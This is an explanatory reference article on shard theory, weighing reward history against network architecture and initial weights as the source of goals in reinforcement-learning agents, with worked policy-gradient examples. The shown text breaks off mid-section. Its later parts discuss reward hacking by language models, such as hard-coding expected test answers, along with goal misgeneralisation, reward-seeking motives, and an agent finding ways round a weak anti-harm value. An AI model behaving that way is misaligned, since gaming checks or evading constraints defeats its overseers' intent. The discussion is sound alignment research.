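# Does reward history, or architecture and initialisation, determine which shards form in reinforcement learning agents?

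## What is a shard, and what does it mean to trace one to reward?

Shard theory is a research programme in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner began it in 2022. They argue that a trained agent is better described as having many local goals than one overall goal. In their account, the agent consists of shards, which are small computations that past rewards built and that each push behaviour in a particular direction when a particular situation activates them. If this is correct, someone who knows which rewards an agent received should be able to work out what it will pursue. A rival explanation attributes much of what an agent pursues to the network's architecture and the weights it had before the first reward. Both sides accept that reward changes networks, but they disagree about how much of the result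 it explains, partly because tracing a goal to reward can mean several things.

### Agents, rewards and networks

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward, which is a number that the designer's rule assigns to what just happened. In most current work, a policy network chooses the actions. This is an artificial neural network that takes the observation as input and outputs a probability for each possible action. Those probabilities depend on the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit influences another. Training adjusts the weights so that actions followed by high reward become more probable.

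As a simple example, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in 8-by-8 mazes that contain an object, such as a red cross. The agent sees the maze as a small colour image and can move up, down, left or right. Reaching the object earns +1 and ends the episode. Every other move earns −0.1, and episodes last at most 200 moves. An agent that reaches the object in ten moves collects 1 − 9 × 0.1 = 0.1, while one that never reaches it collects −20. Every episode uses a new maze, so memorising a route doesn't help.

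The reward schedule is the designer's rule: which situations the agent meets in training, in what order, and what reward each one gives. A reinforcement event is a single occasion on which a reward changes the weights, and the reward history is the full run of such events that one agent actually went through. Schedule and history can come apart, because an agent's own moves help to decide what it runs into. Two agents under the same schedule can have quite different histories if one happened to drift left in its early episodes and the other right. (Some recent systems also improve at a new task with their weights fixed, by drawing on a record of their past interactions; *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses agents of this kind. By the definition just given, that sort of improvement involves no reinforcement event.)

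The architecture is the network's fixed design: its layers, their connections, and the way input reaches them. Brown and Young's agents use a convolutional network, which passes the same small filters over every part of an image. The initialisation is the network's weights at the start of the training being studied, which may be random or come from earlier training on something else. A random seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices. It usually determines both the initial weights and the order or content of the training episodes, so two runs that differ only in their seed usually differ in both. Architecture and initialisation both contribute to inductive bias, which is whatever, apart from the data and the reward, makes a learner settle on one solution when several fit equally well.

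Several solutions often earn the same training reward, a situation called underspecification. An agent that reliably reaches red crosses might be tracking red things, crosses, only red crosses, or any object that stands out from the walls. Each of these features is a proxy, meaning that it accompanies reward in training and an agent can pursue it instead of reward. The difference between the solutions shows only when the situation changes. If a maze contains a red ring and a black cross, an agent that tracks red will go to the ring, and one that tracks crosses will go to the cross. Brown and Young run 100 episodes of this sort for each pair of objects and count which object the agent reaches first. If the designer wanted crosses and the agent efficiently navigates to the ring, this is goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in situations unlike those in training.

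### Pope and Turner's definition

Pope and Turner define a shard as a contextually activated computation that influences decisions and is downstream of past reinforcement events. "Contextually activated" means that the computation influences decisions only in some situations, usually ones that resemble those in which the agent received rewards. "Downstream" means that the computation has its present form because earlier rewards strengthened it.

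The theory began as an account of people. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher, uses friendship as an example. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward circuitry fires. This strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or tell a joke, and those thoughts spread to similar occasions.

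Pope and Turner's standard example is a baby with juice. Sugar on the tongue activates the baby's innate reward circuitry. The reward strengthens whatever computations had just led the baby to drink, making them more likely to run the next time a juice pouch is in view. After enough repetitions the baby has a juice-shard, which has no influence in a room without juice. The baby also has other shards, such as one for playing with toys and another for interacting with adults. A baby that keeps switching between an interesting adult and a bottle is acting on two shards in turn. Although reward caused the juice-shard to form, under the theory the shard should be about juice, as the baby understands it, rather than about the sensation of sweetness or the reward signal itself.

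A theory that lets rewards build almost any value needs to rule something out, and Pope and Turner offer an example. They imagine someone proposing that people have a shard for being timid around sunflowers. They find no past reinforcement that it could have grown from, and conclude that no such shard exists. One reader on the forum where they published objected that sunflowers resemble plenty of things that do have a history in people's lives, such as calm countryside, or places that are neither school nor office. The reader argued that a general timidity about nature could have grown from that history and taken sunflowers as its symbol.

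The objection seems right but limited. With enough freedom to call two situations similar, one can write a reward story for nearly any trait, and the sunflower case rules something out only if the standard of similarity is set beforehand. A reply defending the theory conceded that the right history can produce a great many arrangements of values, so the theory does not forbid wide ranges of them. According to the reply, the best way to refute the theory would be to challenge its assumptions, for instance by showing that the brain does not do reinforcement learning. Artificial agents are a better test than people because every reward a maze agent receives can be recorded, whereas nobody has a complete record of the rewards in a human life.

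Some definitions of a shard leave out its origin. In *Failure modes in a shard theory alignment plan* (2022), Thomas Kwa defines a shard as a contextually activated circuit responsible for some behaviours, and separately describes reward as something that strengthens or weakens shards. The short entry on the theory by Udell and Noosphere89 also defines shards by what they do. A definition that includes the origin assumes an answer to a question that experiments should settle. The neutral term "goal-like circuit" avoids this by referring to any part of a network that tracks some target and moves behaviour towards it, whatever its origin.

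### The prediction in dispute

Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher outside Pope and Turner's group, condensed the theory into nine theses in December 2022. Chan warned that the summary probably misrepresented the group in places, and had reservations about all nine theses. But it contains the strongest published form of the claims at issue, and a later forum discussion, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, still uses the nine theses to summarise the theory.

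Thesis 6 contains two claims about how values form. One is that value formation is very path dependent, meaning that the result is sensitive to the details and order of training. Chan illustrates this with a simple learner that estimates the reward for each action, starts with all the estimates too low, and always takes the action that currently looks best. The first route that gives any reward then looks better than every untried route, so the learner follows it forever, even if a much better one lies next to it. Shard theorists expect strong path dependence in nearly all current reinforcement learning methods, including those that train policy networks.

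The other claim in thesis 6 is that value formation is relatively independent of architecture. A large convolutional network and a large transformer (the design behind today's language models) should end up with qualitatively similar values if they are given the same training data in the same order. Chan says only that shard theorists "sometimes" make this claim, and calls it very controversial. A defender of the theory later added that the claim holds only if the two networks are equally capable and receive the same reinforcement signals.

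Thesis 7 states, "We can reliably shape an agent's final values by changing the reward schedule." This requires a dependable mapping from descriptions of training to final values, which designers can use to work backwards from the values they want to a schedule that produces them. Path dependence does not imply such control. If the path is sensitive to small differences in the random initial weights, designers can keep the schedule fixed and still get different values from one run to the next. Chan raises this possibility, which thesis 7 assumes is false.

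Turner's wording is close to thesis 7. Discussing his team's experiments with a maze-solving network, he listed "we can predict what goals agents will form by considering their reinforcement schedules" among the claims he considered characteristic of shard theory. He also listed the claim that agents will have multiple goals, each active in some contexts. According to another, one can predict which goals will be active in a situation by asking which past reinforcement events bear on it (in those mazes, for example, whether the cheese that the agent seeks is near the top-right corner). The remaining claims were that goals consist of smaller circuits, or subshards, that researchers can separately influence, and that it is more useful to think of agents in this way than as optimising a fixed objective.

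The claims about activation and formation are separate. Someone who knows an existing goal's triggers could predict well when it will be active without knowing why the agent acquired it. Only the claim about formation conflicts with the rival explanation. Turner thought that even using it to "loosely predict" what a training process will produce would be a clear gain.

Other sympathetic accounts give the network a larger role than theses 6 and 7 suggest. Leon Lang, who had not read Chan's distillation, wrote a second one, *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* (2023). On his reading of the theory, the resulting agent depends on the reward function and also on the initialisation, learning algorithm, training curriculum and environment. Lang also found that the theory did not yet make enough concrete, formal predictions to count as a theory of how trained agents get their values. According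 to Kwa, the theory's plan for alignment requires that the map from reward schedule to behaviour be "not hopelessly complicated" and that powerful architectures not have huge inductive biases against the properties designers want.

One reason to expect the starting point to matter little comes from the human case. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023), Pope said that the genome sets the initialisation of the brain's cortices, and that this starting structure mostly stores little information about behaviour, though the genome does specify some circuits exactly. If the starting state holds almost no information about what to value, then the values must come from learning. This is a reasonable argument about where the content of values comes from, but a weaker one about which of two possible values an agent ends up with. Random weights contain no concept of a cross, yet they might still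 tip a network towards crosses and away from redness when either would have worked, because choosing between two options takes only one bit of information.

### Existence, content and selection

The argument from the genome shows that "this goal comes from reward" can be true in one sense and doubtful in another. None of the works above separates the senses, so the division that follows, and its labels, are this reference's own. Reward traceability is the property that reward history can explain a goal-like circuit. It has three readings:

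- Existence: without reward, the circuit would not be there.
- Content: the circuit's target is something that went along with reward in training.
- Selection: reward history explains why the agent learned this target and not another that fitted the rewards equally well.

For an agent that starts from random weights, the existence reading is nearly trivial. David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022), an early overview of the programme, says that the computations in a newborn's untrained cortex are random, so its actions are random too, apart from reflexes that the brainstem supplies. Similarly, an untrained maze network may happen to favour moving left, but it does not find its way round walls to a cross, and without a reward signal it never would. Someone who thinks that architecture decides everything of interest about goals can accept all this. The existence reading becomes a real question only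 when the network has learned a good deal before the rewards begin, as a language model has, because the circuit might then be older than the first reward.

The content reading is a stronger claim, and it could turn out false. It would be false of an agent that trained with red crosses placed all over the maze but ended up heading for the bottom-left corner, because its target would be something that never went along with reward. Udell argues that such cases should be rare because repetition filters out whatever does not reliably go along with reward. When a baby first gets a lollipop into its mouth, reward strengthens everything that was active in the preceding moments, including pointless twitches. The twitches do not reliably come before later rewards and are as likely to precede a bad outcome, so they do not keep getting stronger. Reaching for bright red disks keeps leading to reward,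 so it does.

Defenders of the rival explanation have little reason to object, since they also suppose that the network picks from among the proxies that reward allows. Preferences are harder to trace to reward when they concern things the agent never met in training. Brown and Young also test their agents on green objects and two new shapes, none of which was a training goal for any agent in the runs without distractors. If an agent favours one of these, its preference can be connected to past reward only through the object's similarity to goals that were rewarded. This is the sunflower problem again, with the further difficulty that what counts as similar depends partly on how the network processes images.

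The two explanations conflict over selection. In the earlier example, the agent's training mazes contain a red cross and nothing else. Let π_red be a policy that heads for red things and π_cross a policy that heads for crosses, and write J(π) for the average reward that a policy collects in training. The two policies take the same steps in every training maze, so J(π_red) = J(π_cross). Every reinforcement event that rewarded approaching red also rewarded approaching a cross. If the trained agent prefers crosses, its reward history explains why it does not seek blue rings, which it never met, but cannot by itself explain why it seeks crosses rather than red things. The architecture and the initial weights are the obvious candidates for what else determined that preference.

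With a different schedule, reward could have favoured one target over the other. Some of Brown and Young's training runs include a distractor, a second object that has no effect on reward. If the distractor is a black cross, an agent that heads for any cross will waste moves on it, losing 0.1 reward per move, so π_red earns more than π_cross. If the agent then ends up tracking red, reward history explains why it tracks red rather than crosses. The same circuit can therefore be traceable to reward, in the selection sense, relative to one alternative but not another.

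On Udell's account, with enough reinforcement events, every proxy that the agent can represent and that brings in some additional reward gains a lasting influence on the agent. Udell contrasts this with a view on which a single proxy, picked at random from those that fit, becomes the learned value. If Udell is right, the agent from the red-cross mazes has one shard for red and another for crosses, and reward did not have to select between them. But the two shards still conflict when the red ring and the black cross appear together, and one of them will usually prevail. Explaining why the agent chose that target then requires explaining why that shard is stronger. Architecture also still matters, because reward can only train a shard for a feature that the network can detect.

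The difference between reward history and reward schedule further complicates the selection reading. An agent's initial weights influence its first moves, which affect the rewards it meets. Suppose an agent found one kind of object early, by luck, and kept to it. Its reward history explains the preference, and its initial weights explain the history. That may be enough for a researcher trying to understand one finished agent, but not for a designer who wants to rely on thesis 7. The designer writes only the schedule and has to know before training which goal it will produce.

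## How can reward build a goal-like circuit?

Rewards can explain an agent's goals only if they cause lasting changes in its network. Shard theorists usually discuss policy-gradient methods, which use one formula to turn rewards into such changes. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) set out this formula and named the algorithms that use it REINFORCE. Newer methods such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) refine the same idea.

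### The policy-gradient update

Suppose an agent in situation s takes action a and receives reward R. Each weight w in its network then changes by

Δw = α × (R − b) × ∂ log π(a | s) / ∂w

Here π(a | s) is the probability the network gave to the action it took. The last factor is the slope of the logarithm of that probability with respect to the weight, so it measures how much a small increase in the weight would have raised or lowered the action's probability. The middle factor is the reward minus a baseline b, which is usually an estimate of the reward the agent normally gets in that situation. The update therefore makes the action more probable if the reward was above the baseline and less probable if it was below. The learning rate α sets the size of the step. Williams proved that these updates, averaged over the randomness in the agent's choices, move the weights in a direction that raises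 expected reward.

A simple example is an agent with one weight, w, that decides only whether to approach an object. It approaches with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w)), the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The learning rate is 1, approaching earns a reward of 1, staying away earns 0, and there is no baseline. If w starts at 0, p is 0.50. If the agent approaches, the slope is 1 − p = 0.5, so w rises by 0.5 and p rises to 0.62. If it stays away, the reward is zero and w doesn't change. A second rewarded approach would add 0.38 to w and raise p to 0.71. The steps keep shrinking, and once p reaches 0.99, a rewarded approach adds only 0.01 to w.

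With a baseline of 0.5, the first approach adds 0.25 instead. Staying away also adds 0.25, because its reward is below the baseline, which makes staying away less likely, and approaching is the only alternative. The average change is 0.25 with or without the baseline, but with it the change no longer depends on whether the agent happened to approach. OpenAI's *Intro to Policy Optimization*, a teaching text, explains that baselines are used in practice because they reduce how much the update varies between samples without changing its average.

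Now suppose the agent earns 1 whatever it does, and the baseline is also 1. Then R − b is always zero and no weight ever changes. (Without a baseline, the weight would go up by 0.5 after an approach and down by 0.5 after staying away, which averages to zero.) The agent learns from a reward only if it differs from what the agent would have got anyway. Under the definition used here, a reward that changes no weights isn't a reinforcement event, so counting every reward an agent received can greatly overstate how much it learned from reward.

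### What a reward strengthens

The agent above receives no input, but Williams also covers a unit whose weight multiplies an input x. The slope is then (y − p)x, where y is 1 if the agent approached and 0 if it did not. Let x be 1 when a detector for red things is active and 0 otherwise. Reward then changes the weight only when something red is in view, and a rewarded approach increases it. After some training, the agent has a link from redness to approaching, which was built by rewards received when something red was in view and affects behaviour only when something red is in view. This link is about the smallest thing that could fit Pope and Turner's definition of a shard. In larger networks, backpropagation extends the calculation to earlier layers by working out how each weight contributed to the action.

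Reward can link a detector to an action even if no computation connected them before. Suppose the red detector's weight starts at zero, so redness has no influence on what the agent does. If the agent approaches by chance while the detector is active, and reward follows, a link forms between them. This is a counterexample to the original wording of Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, published in 2022 under the name TurnTrout, which said roughly that reward strengthens the computations that were active before it. Turner corrected the text that November because the statement is not true in general, and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations.

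The agent still has to perform the action. If w starts at −5, the agent approaches about once in 150 opportunities. The first success would add almost 1 to the weight, but an agent that trains briefly, or that finds another source of reward first, may never have that success. A baseline helps little here. When an action turns out badly, its lost probability goes to the alternatives, but in the usual set-up the largest share goes to those that were already likely, and an action the network almost never takes gains almost nothing.

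Because an agent learns mainly from what it does, two agents on the same schedule can end up with different histories. By contrast, as OpenAI points out, the data in ordinary supervised learning stay the same whatever the network does. If two copies of the one-weight agent are trained without a baseline, they can differ after a single decision. A copy that approached now has a 62% chance of approaching again, while one that didn't still has a 50% chance. The second copy will probably catch up in this small example, but in a world with many sources of reward it may settle on something else.

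Udell's *Shard Theory* extends this idea to agents that can foresee how experience will change them. He describes someone who turns down a place at a prestigious law school because they expect the environment to encourage an egotistical streak they dislike. On his account, the person's other shards are steering away from events that would strengthen a rival shard. He explains most people's avoidance of heroin in the same way. If trained agents did this, a designer would have even less control over which parts of a reward schedule become reward history. The simple update needs no foresight, though, because it requires only that actions affect what comes next.

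### From reflexes to longer behaviour

Most goals take more than one action to reach. In Williams's version for episodes with a single reward at the end, every action in the episode shares the credit. A common refinement credits each action only with the rewards that came after it. In a successful ten-move episode in Brown and Young's mazes, which have a small penalty for each move, the last move would get a credit of 1, the fifth 0.5 and the first 0.1, before subtracting any baseline. This is still crude, because a pointless detour on the way to the object also gets credit. The formula doesn't separately measure which moves mattered, so it takes many episodes for accidental credit to average out.

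Shard theorists think that agents learn longer behaviours backwards, starting with the steps closest to the reward. In *robustness of positive values*, Turner describes how the baby might learn to seek juice this way. The baby first learns to drink when juice is directly in front of it. Later it happens to turn towards some juice nearby, the drinking reflex takes over, and the reward strengthens turning as well. Later still it wanders around a room until it comes close to some juice. Its existing reflexes make it turn and drink, and it begins to learn to go to where the juice is.

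The update explains why the order matters. Suppose the baby turns towards the juice half the time, and never gets any if it doesn't turn. With the same learning rate and reward, the average push towards turning is 0.25 multiplied by the chance that the baby drinks once it has turned. If that chance is 1%, the push is 0.0025. After the drinking reflex has raised the chance to 90%, the push is 0.225, ninety times as strong. Each reflex makes the one that precedes it in the sequence of actions easier to learn. In a similar example from Udell, a baby's crying brings a lollipop within reach, and the reward strengthens both the crying and the reaching. He calls the simple pieces subshards and thinks a typical shard is a chain of many of them, which responds to a wider range of situations than any one piece would.

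Turner says the chain eventually develops into a planning process that can weigh juice against friends, but this is the least developed part of the account. Chained reflexes can look like the pursuit of a goal in familiar surroundings. A baby that works out a new route to the kitchen must be using more than chained reflexes, however, and Turner does not explain the steps by which reward would build that ability.

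Chaining also suggests that some values should grow more easily than others. Turner compares the juice-shard with a shard formed by penalising an AI for killing people. Seeking juice leads to more juice and so to more reinforcement, whereas refraining from killing leads to nothing in particular. He therefore expects the second shard to stay "stubby", and the AI might find ways round it to serve its other values. He would rather train an AI to protect people, which gives it something to seek. Turner presents this as a guess, but it is consistent with how updates are calculated, because an agent that reliably avoids the penalised situation gets its usual reward and the updates stop.

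### How many proxies does reward build in?

Udell claims that reward gives every useful proxy some influence over the agent because credit assignment is imprecise. He suggests that a baby's brain might strengthen whatever computations ran during the last thirty seconds but not just before, so everything that helped the baby get a lollipop receives some credit. Because real tasks come mixed together and in endlessly varying arrangements, many different combinations of computations help the baby, and more training produces more proxies. He concludes that instilling a particular value should be fairly easy, since the designer only has to make sure that pursuing it brings some extra reward during training.

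The word "extra" matters because, under the policy-gradient update, a proxy gains weight most easily while it can still increase the agent's reward. If an agent already approaches with probability 0.99 when a detector for a second feature first becomes active, a rewarded approach adds only 0.01 to that detector's weight, compared with 0.5 for a detector that was active at the start. Udell's conclusion is reasonable for a proxy that helps in situations the others miss, because the agent still has reward to gain there. It is much less informative about a redundant proxy, such as redness when every red object in training is also a cross.

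### Does an agent trained on reward come to want reward?

Turner argues in his essay that an agent whose goals were built by reward generally won't end up pursuing reward itself. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. When the button is pressed, the robot's network is processing trash, cans and how to grip things, and the updates build on those computations. The robot may later discover that the button causes the updates, but by then training has given it computations that steer it towards putting trash away, and none that steer it towards the button. Turner adds that an intelligent robot of this kind would have a reason not to press the button, since doing so would train it to press buttons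 instead of collecting trash.

On this view, a reward function is better understood as a tool for shaping a network than as a description of what the designer wants, so designers should ask which computations a reward will strengthen rather than look for a reward that would be safe to maximise.

One objection to Turner's account is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce agents that seek high reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that pursue genetic fitness. He adds that if the goal in every training maze is the only red object, selecting for reward equally selects for reaching red objects. This refutes the claim that training must produce reward-seekers, but it doesn't show that training won't produce them, because selection favours both kinds of agent equally. Turner therefore needs something other than reward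 to explain which kind forms. In his story, the difference is that the robot's network already represents trash when training begins but doesn't yet represent reward.

Another reply cites theorems guaranteeing that certain algorithms end up with the policy that collects the most reward. Turner answers that these guarantees depend on the algorithm taking every option into account, however remote. An algorithm that met this condition would eventually send its agent across the world to take cocaine if cocaine were rewarding enough. Real agents don't explore that thoroughly, and one that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

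Turner accepts that the choice of algorithm can matter. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without building a model of the environment to plan with. Some other agents are designed to pursue reward. AIXI, an idealised agent, picks the actions with the highest expected reward across all computable environments. A program that searches ahead for the moves with the highest predicted reward also pursues reward by design, in a more modest way.

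The limit is also hard to maintain because a policy-gradient method can train a network that runs its own search for reward. For example, an agent might choose between two levers, where only one gives reward at a time and which one does changes occasionally. A network without memory learns to pull whichever lever has been giving reward, and after a change it keeps pulling the old lever until further updates change its behaviour. A network that has memory and receives its past rewards as input can learn to switch after a few failures without further weight updates. It is unclear whether this makes it a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, since pulling levers involves no task apart from the reward. But it shows that an agent can come to track the reward signal if the network can observe it and tracking it helps.

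Varied training may have the same effect. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that when an agent learns both to solve mazes and to write sonnets, thoughts about reward could gain strength from both tasks, while maze-solving skills gain from only one. *Physics of RL* (2026) turns this into a mathematical toy model in which an agent attempts each task either by reasoning about how to get reward or by using a habit specific to that task. Both approaches can reach a perfect score, both improve with use, and improvements partly carry over between tasks. If reasoning about reward starts with an advantage in skill and carries over at least as well as the habits do, it takes over when there are enough different tasks, even if it was rare at first. The rarer it was, the more tasks this requires.

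The result depends on assumptions that the post calls possibly unrealistic, including that getting better at the task by habit doesn't improve performance when the agent reasons about reward. One commenter also observed that arithmetic transfers very well between tasks, though it has nothing to do with seeking reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly describes reward-seeking as only one of a family of motivations that do as well as possible in training, with no special reason to expect it over the others. So diverse training favours whatever is useful in every task, and a desire for reward is one candidate.

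Many people took later reports of "reward hacking" by language models as evidence against Turner. In a reply on his TurnTrout site, he separates two behaviours that the term covers. One is specification gaming, in which the system finds an unintended way to score well, for instance by writing the expected test answers into a program instead of making it work. The other is trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake. Turner says that nearly everything observed so far is specification gaming, which his essay never ruled out. The distinction is fair, but it makes his claim harder to test because, as he says, different motives can produce identical behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues have since tried to measure the motive directly in language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026).

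Turner has withdrawn his 2022 argument that an agent early in training would have no thoughts about reward for the updates to strengthen. Language models are pretrained on text about reward, so they may already have such thoughts before reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously. He would accept that he was wrong if a published case showed a trained system choosing reward over task completion more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and trying to influence the reward signal itself, without anyone having told it to maximise reward or shown it examples of doing so.

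### Where the features come from

Turner changed his estimate without changing his view of how reward works. The update works the same way for a trash-collecting robot and a language model, but he expects different results because the two networks contain different things when the rewards begin. The formula (y − p)x has the same dependence, because reward determines what happens to the weight on x but does not supply x.

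Reward can also improve the detectors, since backpropagation adjusts the earlier layers too. But it has to start from whatever those layers already respond to, and Turner suspects that some changes are much easier to make than others. In his example, a person who already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can quickly learn to run from large furry animals in general, because they already have most of the necessary concepts. Udell doubts that reward alone could supply the concepts in a complex world, because it arrives too rarely to train a capable agent from random weights. He expects the most intelligent systems to also need to learn by predicting their own observations. Pope went further on the podcast AXRP, saying that most of the cognition in both people and language models comes from prediction, with a little reinforcement learning on top to direct it.

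The starting network also affects how quickly rewarded behaviours grow. The research group Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* examines an agent that chooses among a few actions, each with its own adjustable score. The average update to an action's score is proportional to the action's current probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the agent's average. Suppose two actions each earn 1 and have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, while a third earns nothing and has the remaining 0.7. The average reward is 0.3, so the first action's score rises in proportion to 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 and the second's in proportion to 0.07. Although both actions earn the same reward, the first extends a lead it had before any reward was given. Geodesic prove that under smooth, noise-free training, the probability ratio between two equally good actions keeps growing in favour of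 the one that started out more likely, provided that some worse action exists. They caution that a toy model doesn't prove that language models behave this way.

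## How can architecture and initial weights decide which goal forms?

In Geodesic's toy model, when two actions earn the same reward, the one that starts with a lead keeps extending it. The rival explanation of how goals form applies a similar idea to whole goals: when several goals would earn the same reward, some property of the network determines which one forms. This explanation relies on the policy-gradient update, whose formula includes a slope that depends on the network's architecture and current weights.

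Architecture and initial weights can decide which goal forms when training leaves more than one possible. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) points out that modern networks usually have far more weights than they need to fit their training data, and that countless settings of those weights fit it perfectly but give different outputs on new data. An agent trained only on yellow lines faces the same ambiguity as the earlier agent trained on red crosses.

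### Two features and one reward

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for approaching a yellow line and meets nothing else in training. (The objects come from a maze experiment on random seeds, which a later section covers.) Its approach score is the sum of a colour part and a shape part:

score = g_colour × w_colour + g_shape × w_shape

Training changes the two weights, w. The two gains, g, are fixed and set how strongly the network's input stage responds to yellow and to lines, so they belong to the architecture. Each feature contributes to the score only if the object has it. As with the one-weight agent in the previous section, the logistic function turns the score into a probability of approaching. Once the score reaches 5, the agent approaches 99.3% of the time and training has nearly stopped.

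Suppose both weights start at zero, with a gain of 2 for colour and 1 for shape. With a learning rate of 1 and no baseline, the first rewarded approach changes each weight by 0.5 times its gain, adding 1 to the colour weight and 0.5 to the shape weight. Multiplying these weights by their gains gives contributions to the score of 2 and 0.5. Each contribution grows with the square of its gain because the gain scales both the change in the weight and the weight's effect on the score. The ratio stays at 4 to 1, and when the score reaches 5, colour contributes 4 and shape 1.

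If the agent must now choose between a yellow gem and a red line, the gem scores 4 and the line scores 1. If the probability of picking the gem is the logistic function of the difference in scores, it is 1 / (1 + e^(−3)) = 0.95. For an agent with the gains swapped, it is 0.05. The two agents received the same reward for the same behaviour, but the first now pursues yellow things and the second pursues lines.

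The starting weights can have the same effect. Suppose both gains are 1, the colour weight starts at 3 and the shape weight starts at 0. The score then starts at 3, so training adds only 2 more, split evenly between the two weights because the gains are equal. Colour again ends at 4 and shape at 1.

| Agent | Gains (colour, shape) | Starting weights | Final contributions | Chance of picking the gem |
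|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour gain higher | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 | 0.95 |
| Shape gain higher | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 4 | 0.05 |
| Head start for colour | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 4, 1 | 0.95 |
| Either colour-seeking agent, after further reward for red lines | as before | as before | 4, 5 | 0.27 |

So architecture and initialisation can each select the goal while the reward stays the same, and they can produce agents that behave identically, so that no choice between a gem and a line would show which was responsible. The two colour-seeking agents still differ in how they developed. In the agent with the higher colour gain, the whole colour part came from reward, whereas in the agent with the head start, three of the four points were there before the first reward, and it would have approached a yellow line 95% of the time without any training. Further training could also distinguish them, because a rewarded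 approach to a yellow gem would raise the colour part four times as fast in the agent with the higher gain.

The last row of the table adds a second phase of training, in which the agent earns reward for approaching a red line until approaching it scores 5. Only the shape part is active, so it rises from 1 to 5 while colour stays at 4. The chance of picking the gem falls to 0.27. Further reward has overridden the effect of the architecture in one agent and of the starting weights in the other, but it hasn't removed the colour part, since nothing in the second phase penalised approaching yellow things.

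This is less damaging to shard theory than it might look. Both features gained some influence, as Udell predicts, and the agents differ only in which influence is stronger. Thesis 7, that designers can reliably shape final values through the reward schedule, could also hold despite a strong architectural bias. A designer who knew the gains could calculate how much reward for red lines would cancel them. Unknown random starting weights would be a bigger problem, because the designer couldn't make that calculation.

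In this example a small random head start hardly matters, since a starting weight of 0.1 adds only 0.1 to the score. It can matter more in a deeper network. Suppose each part of the score passes through two equal weights in a row, so that its contribution is their product. The update to each weight is then proportional to the other weight, so each contribution grows in proportion to its current size. With equal gains and small steps, contributions that start at 0.04 and 0.01 grow to 4 and 1, and the difference between them grows from 0.03 to 3.

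### What makes a feature salient?

The gains in the example stand for feature salience, which is how quickly a given network comes to rely on a feature compared with other features that predict reward equally well. Most research on salience concerns supervised classifiers, which learn to label inputs correctly. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "availability" for much the same property, and separates it from predictivity, the share of training examples in which a feature points to the right label.

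They generated data with two hidden features, multiplied each by its own factor, which acts like the gain in the worked example, and mixed the results into an input of 100 numbers. When both features were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the amplified one. Enough amplification could make up for a feature being less predictive. In one setting, the network relied far more than an ideal classifier would on a feature amplified 64 times, although it was right only 85% of the time and the other was right 90% of the time. Deeper networks were more biased toward the amplified feature.

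In images, enlarging a feature can have the same effect as amplifying it. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label. The network relied too heavily on the circle when the circle covered more pixels, even if its colour predicted the label less reliably. So salience depends on the images as well as the network. A designer who draws one object larger changes the reward schedule, which includes the situations an agent meets, without changing any reward.

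One of their results seems to contradict the worked example. They found that linear models were nearly unbiased and proved that an idealised linear network has no bias towards available features, yet the agent above has a linear score and a large bias. The likely reason is that their features are noisy. A model that relies too much on one noisy feature makes mistakes, and correcting them moves its weights towards a better balance. The agent that meets only yellow lines gets no such correction, because neither feature is ever wrong.

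Some of the bias is visible before training starts. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made images that each combined one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They passed these through networks with random weights and tested how well a simple linear decoder could recover each feature from the upper layers. Colour was easiest to recover, then shape, then texture. They then trained networks on data in which two features perfectly predicted the label, and the order was the same after training. In one of the two architectures, some layers held less information about shape after training on shape paired with colour than before training.

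This supports the rival explanation, since one could predict from the untrained network which of two equally useful features would dominate. It also gives some support to shard theory, because the same feature dominated in AlexNet and ResNet-50, two architectures of quite different depth. The test is weak, though, because both are convolutional networks. Also, a decoder measures what information a network contains, which may differ from what drives its output.

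Measuring salience before training also matters because, if "salient" just means that the network ended up relying on the feature, saying that colour won because it was more salient explains nothing. This is the rival explanation's version of the sunflower problem. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) acknowledges that availability is much harder to define mathematically than predictivity. Researchers have used the number of weights a network needs to learn a feature, how well a linear decoder can recover it before training, and the length of a pattern of bits. Some measures also reflect the training signal. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation to the true label. Brown and Young instead fit a matrix of saliences to their maze agents' choices.

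### How early features suppress later ones

A feature that a network learns early can stop it from learning others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this gradient starvation. In one of its experiments, a network was trained to tell cats from dogs on images whose brightness revealed which animal they showed. The network failed to learn the animals' whiskers and outlines, though both were still in the images.

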